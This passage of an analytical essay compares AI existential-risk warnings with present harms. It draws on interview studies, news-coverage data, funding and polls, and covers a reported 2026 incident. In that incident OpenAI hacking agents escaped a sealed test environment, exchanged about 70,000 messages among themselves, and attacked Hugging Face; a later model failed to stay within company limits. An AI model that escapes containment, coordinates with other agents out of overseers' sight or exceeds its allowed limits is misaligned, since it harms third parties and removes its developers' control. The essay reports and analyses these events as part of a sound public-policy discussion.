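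Someone who thinks in terms of loss of control would say that the council is using a system whose reasoning its staff can't inspect. The designers wanted it to find fraud, but it finds irregular pay. Two officials can't correct its mistakes as fast as it makes them, and the council can't switch it off because most of the people who could do the work by hand have left. The next version may be worse, since it might investigate claimants and close their cases without anyone checking its decisions.

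Someone concerned with AI's present harms would say that a council took away a tenant's rent money based on a software program's guess. The council's finance director bought the software to save ten salaries, the supplier won't reveal how it calculates its scores, and the tenant, a cleaner, had no chance to object before the payments stopped.

| | Loss of control | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| People and things in view | The system, its designers and the officials who supervise it | The cleaner, the finance director, the supplier and perhaps a lawyer |
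| What went wrong | The system had the wrong target and nobody could correct it in time | The council stopped a payment without evidence and left the cleaner to bear the cost |
| Remedies | Testing, scores that staff can check, power to overrule the system, a working off switch | Appeals, compensation, payments that continue during checks, an end to the contract |
| Time span | From today to more capable versions | From the budget cut to the day the council compensates her |

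Both descriptions are accurate, but each tends to miss something the other shows. Talk of losing control draws attention to the council's dependence on the software, which would be a problem even if every score were right. A lawyer who won the cleaner's case might never notice that dependence. The choices people made are clearer in talk of present harms, because nobody had lost control of anything when the finance director signed the contract. Better control wouldn't necessarily help the cleaner, since a council with perfect command of its software could lower the threshold from 80 to 60 to save more money.

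The comparison gives existential-risk warnings too much credit, since they would seldom mention such an office. The software can't make plans or resist being switched off, so readers would have to work out for themselves how the warnings relate to it. The omission could matter, because *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that how we describe AI systems influences the roles we allow them in society.

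Outside attention can help expose wrongdoing, as it did in the Netherlands, where authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of child benefits fraud. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) credits investigative journalists with helping to bring the scandal to light.

### Who answers for the software

People who work with AI often can't say who is responsible for it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Thirteen people took part both times. Simon, who sold customer-service systems, said that people kept building "bits on bits on bits on bits", so that nobody understood or took responsibility for the whole. Most participants blamed the data when a system was biased, but Manish, a developer, thought his colleagues had no right to use that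 excuse. Paul had sat on an international organisation's ethics committee that broke up without agreeing on any standard, partly because its members couldn't find a way to treat AI as a moral agent.

Participants also tended to leave difficult choices to others. Marco, who held a senior post in AI policy, said his side told people that they had to choose between competing aims and that it wouldn't blame them for either choice. Erik was an exception. When a government wanted his company to automate a university's scholarship decisions, he blocked the project.

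Simon made his remark in 2021, about two years before the extinction statement, so warnings of extinction didn't create this confusion. The warnings may still have made it easier to ignore, but the interviews can't show whether they did. The participants were English-speaking professionals recruited through online AI events, so they don't represent everybody who builds or buys these systems.

### Do warnings hide the present?

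Chubb and colleagues interviewed scholars in the summer of 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Most of the scholars thought that the best-known stories about AI hid the role it already played in society. They disagreed about how likely superintelligence was, but they agreed that the subject drew attention away from what AI could already do. One suggested that this happened because writers such as Bostrom can illustrate the danger with vivid thought experiments, which make it easy to talk about, though the easiest risk to describe isn't necessarily the greatest.

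Another scholar proposed replacing "AI" with "software" to test whether a story still makes sense. "AI has taken over the benefits office" sounds like an invasion, but changing "AI" to "software" makes most people wonder who installed the software.

The interviews are good evidence of what these scholars believed in 2020, but weak evidence of what the public noticed. Chubb and colleagues asked which stories were missing, a question that invites people to name some, and they say they did not study the stories themselves. The scholars also blamed films, especially *The Terminator*, and technology companies that present AI as the answer to every problem. A promise that AI will fix the health service can distract people from the software already in use there as much as a prediction of doom can. One scientist dismissed both kinds of fear, arguing that no system could do anything like what most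 humans can do, a claim that is much less convincing now.

The opposite view is that a warning about the future gets people talking about AI in general, including its present uses. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) found that many people signed the pause letter for this reason. The two MIT students emailed 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through interviews. Hardly anyone signed in the serious hope of a six-month pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he disagreed with almost every line. He wanted to deal with the "clear and present danger" first, and he saw the letter as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

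The signatories' worries included misinformation, fraud, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs and the concentration of power. Many hoped the letter would make regulators pay attention. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter led to proposals for regulation even though the pause failed.

This coursework was not peer-reviewed, and the people who answered the email may differ from the three-quarters who didn't. It shows what some signatories wanted, not what they achieved. Newspaper readers saw the letter and a few famous names, and very few can have known why Vardi signed.

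According to Anthis and colleagues, when someone argues that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry, people may remember only the first claim, which excites investors. Altman has credited Yudkowsky, who wanted to slow AI down, with an important part in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues present this selective memory as a plausible mechanism and did not measure its effect. But if people can forget a warning's call for regulation, a signatory's private worry about chatbot companions is unlikely to be noticed. Some listeners will miss the whole message. Sergio, one of the professionals they interviewed, said he stopped paying attention whenever he heard the word "catastrophic".

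### When small harms add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the sharp contrast between present harm and existential danger. Geoffrey Hinton drew that contrast in 2023, when he told CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that AI could lead to existential catastrophe by two routes.

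The decisive hypothesis, which she treats as the conventional view, is that a superintelligent system could cause an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the systems people depend on, until a further shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may do irreversible damage.

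She borrows her account of how this could happen from the study of complex systems:

1. AI causes a local disturbance, such as an error in one company's trading software.
2. The disturbance spreads because other systems depend on the one that failed.
3. Feedback makes it worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. The whole system passes a critical threshold, after which a small shock can change it abruptly.

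Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where fake material has made rational public debate almost impossible, criminals have recruited household devices into networks that attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. No superintelligence has taken over, and an official might have dealt with any one of these problems separately.

On this view, one cleaner's eviction isn't an existential risk. But if hundreds of councils buy the same scoring software, dismiss the same kind of staff and lose the trust of the people they serve, a cyberattack or deep recession might hit a state that can no longer pay anyone by hand. The loss-of-control description already included this dependence on software, and the present-harms description explains how it arose.

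The last step is the weakest, because Kasirzadeh needs a collapse that is permanent as well as terrible, and societies have rebuilt after wars and depressions. She leaves it to other work to establish where the critical threshold lies. Without an answer, almost any harm might count as a contribution to catastrophe, and it would be hard to show that a particular harm didn't. Someone who cares mainly about accumulation might also give little attention to a harm that stays confined to a small group, yet the council wronged the cleaner whether or not her case helps to bring down a civilisation. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social risk has existential implications.

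Even if she is right, existential-risk warnings may not draw people's attention to benefits software. She has shown how the two subjects could be connected, but an audience that hears only about superintelligence may never connect them. The connection may be easier to make since the incidents of 2026, in which existing systems broke out of their test environments.

### What newspapers covered

Allaham and colleagues collected English-language online articles about AI from January 2022 to October 2024 and kept those from national news outlets. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the articles that reported harmful effects and to sort those effects into categories. The final set had 16,312 articles from 27 countries.

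| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

The shares add up to 115 percent because an article can report several kinds of risk. Existential risk appeared in about one article in 14, and discrimination alone appeared in nearly twice as many, at 13 percent. So coverage of existential risk did not displace coverage of present harms in this sample. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets.

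Because of paywalls and dead links, Allaham and colleagues could read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. In a test, GPT-4o put about 15 percent of the harms into clearly wrong categories, and it did so badly with some categories, including those for AI governance and for structure and power, that the researchers dropped them. Their figures therefore cover lost jobs but not how often newspapers discussed who profits from AI and who is accountable for it. The figures also combine nearly three years of articles, so they don't show whether the mix of harms changed after the warnings of spring 2023.

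Counting articles also gives a paragraph on page 30 the same weight as a front-page story. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a dissertation on British coverage of AI as an existential risk, explains the problem with agenda-setting theory. According to this theory, audiences judge an issue's importance partly by its position in the news and by how much coverage it gets. A few prominent stories about extinction could therefore have more influence than their number suggests.

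Journalists seem to pay more attention to tangible harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with academic papers on AI risk and finds that misinformation is more prominent in the news. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study of three newspapers in which journalists often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, but also showed governments, companies, experts and citizens struggling for power over it.

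Product news may crowd out coverage of AI's present role in society more than existential-risk warnings do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60 percent of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Anthis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, which gave relatively more attention to components such as smart-home devices than Twitter posts did. Smart-speaker reviews cover AI that people already use, but they usually treat the speaker as a purchase and include little about who is responsible for it.

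### A smaller share of a larger total

Percentages like these measure shares of attention, and the amount of attention can rise while the share falls. Suppose a parliamentary committee used to spend 20 hours on AI, ten of them on present harms, and now gives present harms 30 percent of its AI time. If warnings of extinction have raised the total to 50 hours, present harms get 15, but if the total is still 20, they get only six.

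What the attention is for determines whether its amount or its share matters more. An inquiry into benefits software might need 12 hours, so the committee could finish it in the first case above but not in the second. The share matters more when topics compete for a single opportunity, such as the one AI bill a government will find time for this year.

Hoes and Gilardi's readers could worry about both existential risk and present harms, and Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's announcement that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Institutions, however, sometimes have to choose which to address. The most direct attempt to find out whether they had neglected present harms as a result is the 2023 analysis of searches and donations that Swoboda and colleagues relied on. Its author disclosed working in AI governance and being closer to people who worry about existential risk than to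 those who concentrate on present harms.

The analysis used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for 14 topics, people and organisations, allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for copyright and AI ethics fell, while those for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose. The largest fall, for copyright, was a modest 0.3 of a standard deviation. The estimates assume that nothing outside the model affected both interest in existential risk and these searches, which the author admits is unlikely. The model also showed only a small effect, 0.1 of a standard deviation, on searches for Yudkowsky, who is famous mainly for warning about existential risk, so it could easily miss some displacement of attention from the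 other topics.

The figures for donations are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though without a timetable. These donors hadn't abandoned the field. But foundations can take many months to agree a grant, so the events of May 2023 may have had little influence on the grants made that August, and the figures end in 2023. They also don't show what the donors would have given if nobody had warned of extinction.

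Members of the United States Congress also responded to present harms. Between June and November 2023 they introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and election interference. Introducing a bill takes little work, so a law with money for enforcement would be better evidence of where Congress put its effort.

The analysis's clearest sign of displacement comes from the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down misinformation, bias or automation, which they thought existing international and domestic processes could handle better. There is some sense in this, because a benefits office is subject to national law, whereas an uncontrollable system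 would affect every country.

A summit has a limited number of roundtables, so one subject can displace another. Whether present harms lost anything depends on what would have happened without the warnings. The British government might have held no summit, and then there would have been no roundtable on present harms. Or ministers might have spent that year hearing about people whose benefits were wrongly stopped, and held a different summit.

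## The warnings of 2026 and what followed

In 2023, people who warned that AI could escape its makers' control had to ask listeners to imagine it. By September 2026, they could point to something that had already happened, which made the warnings easier to believe but made their effect harder to measure.

### From a breach to an accord

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. These agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI meant to keep them in a sealed environment, but between 11 and 13 July they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* (2026). METR found that about 1,200 agents that should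 have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his charge that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly replied that Coxon was right, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic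 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported the next morning that Hubinger had also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Five days after the resignation, paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the thread's views at 169 million, though one person can account for many views.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first of these. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that it was time to pace development. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down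 and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Politicians disagreed more sharply. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that month to ban the development of superintelligence. Donald Trump called the idea of an AI apocalypse a "hoax" and said, as quoted in Salon, that the country needed only a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also argued that restraint would help China. Ursula von der Leyen, who had repeated the extinction statement in 2023, was more cautious. She told the European Parliament that she would hold talks with the leading laboratories and work with other countries on model evaluation and early warning, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a report in Ukrainian.

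On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

### A warning that names companies

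Critics of the 2023 extinction statement complained that it named no builder, date or remedy. Coxon's thread gave all three. He named two companies that were building AI, gave the end of the decade as the date his colleagues feared, and said that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also objected that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", its staff messaging service.

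Coxon's thread gave ordinary readers much less to do. He addressed his appeal to researchers at AI laboratories, asking whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Only a few thousand people in an audience of many millions could act on that.

The warning also changed as people repeated it. Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, to about 2036, but paddo summarised it as a chance of extinction "this decade", which had about four years left. The two men's caveats also spread less widely than the headline. Coxon told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction, and NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes Hubinger's remark that the risk from present models was low. Hubinger was worried about a superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improved themselves.

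### The argument over marketing

Coxon seems to have expected people to call his warning advertising, because he wrote in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, replied in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still sell AI. He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and he thinks warnings of extinction help to justify those valuations, "intentional or not".

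Serazio's own research fits this argument awkwardly. He studied more than 70 recent commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In television commercials, companies show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter, and they evidently don't think customers want to hear about extinction. Serazio could reasonably answer that investors and customers are different audiences, but in that case his joke that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle your emails doesn't describe how companies sell AI to office workers.

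The newsletter Big Technology took the opposite view, arguing that the researchers' warnings had led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. If the warnings were marketing, it wrote, they were "a massive failure". As with the pause letter, this is better evidence about what the speakers planned than about whether the warnings sell AI. Big Technology also wrote only that the warnings "could" slow the companies' plans to go public.

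The newsletter also noted that speaking out can benefit the speaker, who may get podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group. Coxon's case offers some evidence against a self-interested motive. He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before their shares vest, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. If he had wanted to profit from Anthropic's valuation, he could have waited two more months. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which he would have had little reason to volunteer if he only wanted to make the story as damaging as possible.

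By this point many critics had stopped disputing the sincerity of the warnings. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith but criticizes how journalists handled their claims. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, Coxon asked viewers to consider the July hacking, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether that was all Coxon had. He adds that no one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at 10 percent. Ball says fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse urgently need laws. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher at University College London, who worries that existential claims may create a smokescreen, deliberately or not.

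Ball also compares two descriptions of the breach. Many reporters wrote that the model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell instead described a security failure by OpenAI. She said that the company had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet, and that they could have turned the system off at any time if they had been paying attention. She is right that this was not a loss of control in the strict sense, because OpenAI could still stop its agents. But the company took about a week to work out that they were responsible, and until then it didn't know it needed to stop them. The facts Mitchell gives could therefore make someone who already worries about loss of control more worried.

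Salon makes a related accusation, that talk of AI breaking containment is an "accountability sink" that leaves nobody to blame. This fits the phrase "gone rogue" well but fits Coxon badly, since he blamed two companies by name.

### Witnesses and forecasters

Other critics questioned whether laboratory staff were the right people to ask. The linguist Emily Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Prospect magazine, which quotes her, argues that broadcasters believe industry insiders too readily and put the industry's critics in a "sceptics box". Its example is the BBC's Newsnight, where the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

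The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI companies, thought that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but Talking Points Memo quotes him calling the account a "disconcerting (and plausible) firsthand perspective" on the thinking at two leading laboratories. The site's writer adds, agreeing with Marcus, that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect the disaster to begin.

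Marcus's mixed verdict makes sense if we separate what an insider has seen from what he predicts. If a nurse resigns and says that her hospital is skipping infection checks and that this will cause a national epidemic, she is an excellent source on the checks. But we would want someone who studies how diseases spread to assess the risk of an epidemic. Coxon is likewise a good witness to what his colleagues say in private, including the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time" that he told Wired he had heard at Anthropic. His job gave him no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would kill eight billion people. The analogy is imperfect, because epidemiologists can check their forecasts against earlier epidemics, while no profession has a record of predicting human extinction.

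The critics are right that Hubinger's 10 percent is a judgement and not a measurement. Big Technology calls the risk "completely unquantifiable", which is fair if it means that nobody can calculate the figure. But the true risk could be higher than Hubinger's estimate as well as lower, so the uncertainty doesn't show that it is close to zero.

### What the companies lost and gained

In 2026 the companies did well, as we might expect if their warnings were advertising, but they also suffered for the warnings, as we might expect if the alarm was sincere.

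The companies suffered real losses. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused training again (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the company's limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, was investigating both companies and others.

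Anthropic and OpenAI also gained financially. Anthropic's sales reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion* (2026). In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*).

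Neither list shows why anyone issued a warning, since a sincere warning can earn a company money and a calculated one can lose it money. Internal messages would be better evidence of what a company's leaders expected when they spoke. The gains are an especially poor guide to Coxon's motives, because he had given up his share of them.

The lists are also a poor measure of the warnings' effects. Both companies' August pauses came before Coxon resigned, so his thread can't have caused them, and the later pause and the shelved release followed from what OpenAI's own systems did. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) dates the start of the investigation to before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The gains are also hard to attribute to the warnings. Anthropic reached its $65 billion rate more than a month before the thread, and OpenAI released a much stronger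 model, GPT-6 Astra, in the week of September that ended five days before the thread. An investor who paid more for OpenAI that month could have been responding to the model without having read any warning about extinction.

These events neither strengthen nor weaken by much the idea that the warnings help sell AI. By mid-September nearly every leading American laboratory had joined the discussion, which left hardly any silent ones for comparison. Even Zuckerberg, who saw no need for a general slowdown, was citing a safety delay at his own company.

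The companies' influence over rules is easier to trace. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three weeks later it signed an unenforceable accord whose only signatories were the president and six companies. That fits the prediction that companies will endorse regulation in general while avoiding rules that bind them. Trump similarly described the accord as a "constitution" for the companies to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

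But the president had rejected guardrails before the companies arrived, so a voluntary accord may have been the most he would sign. The outcome would look the same if the companies had asked for a binding law and he had refused. A fairer test will come when a legislature votes on a bill with penalties. The accord does count against the idea that companies use warnings to burden their smaller rivals, since it is voluntary and imposes no obligations on them.

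The informing account predicts that officials will adopt measures aimed at the danger. The accord and von der Leyen's plans include modest measures of that kind, namely outside audits and early warning. But Trump agreed to the accord while maintaining that the danger was a hoax, so at least one signatory seems not to have accepted the warnings.

### Polls before and after September

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction many times in 2025 and 2026, but they asked different questions, so the results can't be read as a trend. In October 2025, 53 percent told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a Politico poll of 13 to 15 September 2026, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of this. In October 2026, 33 percent told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a high risk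 of human extinction.

The polls' answers agree better than their headlines if we compare similar categories. In the Politico poll, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and 20 percent saw a significant risk, a total of 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who told Ipsos that the risk was high. Another 26 percent, the rest of Politico's majority, chose "moderate". Interfax's Russian summary, *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество*, reports that 7 percent saw no risk at all and 15 percent didn't know. Even small changes in wording matter. When YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race, 41 percent were concerned, and some of them may have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

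For years, people have answered the same question about how concerned they are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| When | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The first two figures come from YouGov (2023) and YouGov (2023), and the third from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The first poll took place 12 days after the date on the pause letter, and the extinction statement came out between the first poll and the second. So the two best-known warnings of 2023 did not start a lasting rise in concern. But there is no earlier figure, so the pause letter may have caused a brief jump that faded by the end of the year. Concern might also have fallen faster without the warnings.

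A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion titled *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, thought the question's wording probably biased the answers, since it mentions the end of the human race to people who may never have considered it. That could make every figure in the table too high, but it matters less for the trend, because the bias should be about the same each time.

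YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, splits the same question by ideology. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

Both groups could have heard about the breach and the resignation, so news of either was probably not enough by itself to alarm people. Politics probably accounts for much of the difference. Trump dismissed the danger and sat with the company heads at the White House, which would reassure many of his supporters and worry his opponents. Democrats' confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had already fallen after he took office. But a comparison of 2023 with 2026 can't show when liberals changed their minds, and much of the rise may have come before September.

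Support for a pause was less partisan. In the Politico poll, 48 percent of Americans wanted one and 31 percent wanted development to continue. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44 percent wanted a pause and 40 percent didn't. But Irtafax reports that nearly half of his voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if that meant taking risks. The pollster, Public First, asked the same question in Britain, France, Germany, Spain and Canada, and support ranged from 45 to 51 percent across the six countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll taken later the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

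These polls were taken during the two weeks when the subject was discussed more than ever before, and none repeats a poll from the summer exactly. Trust in AI companies was already low in February, but no pollster appears to have repeated the February question since September.

The October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos gives better evidence on whether the warnings distracted people from present harms. After a month of headlines about extinction, far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65 percent) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62 percent) than saw a high risk of extinction. This would be surprising if the warnings had pushed present harms out of people's minds. The result is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, though the poll can't show what people would have said about jobs if Coxon had stayed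 at Anthropic. Hacking may have ranked first partly because of the breach.

SmarterArticles asks why people who expect AI to destroy humanity keep using chatbots. In the October 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used one found it at least somewhat helpful. Using chatbots while holding that belief is less contradictory than it seems. Coxon himself says that current models can't cause extinction, and one person cancelling a subscription does practically nothing to prevent superintelligence. Half of the Americans in the October poll thought AI was good for them personally, and 57 percent thought it was bad for society.

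To separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents, pollsters would have had to ask the same question every week from June. A rise after mid-July would point to the breach, one in late August to METR's report, and one after 8 September to the thread. Even then, the effects would not be entirely separate, because Coxon used the breach to explain on CNN how AI could cause extinction.
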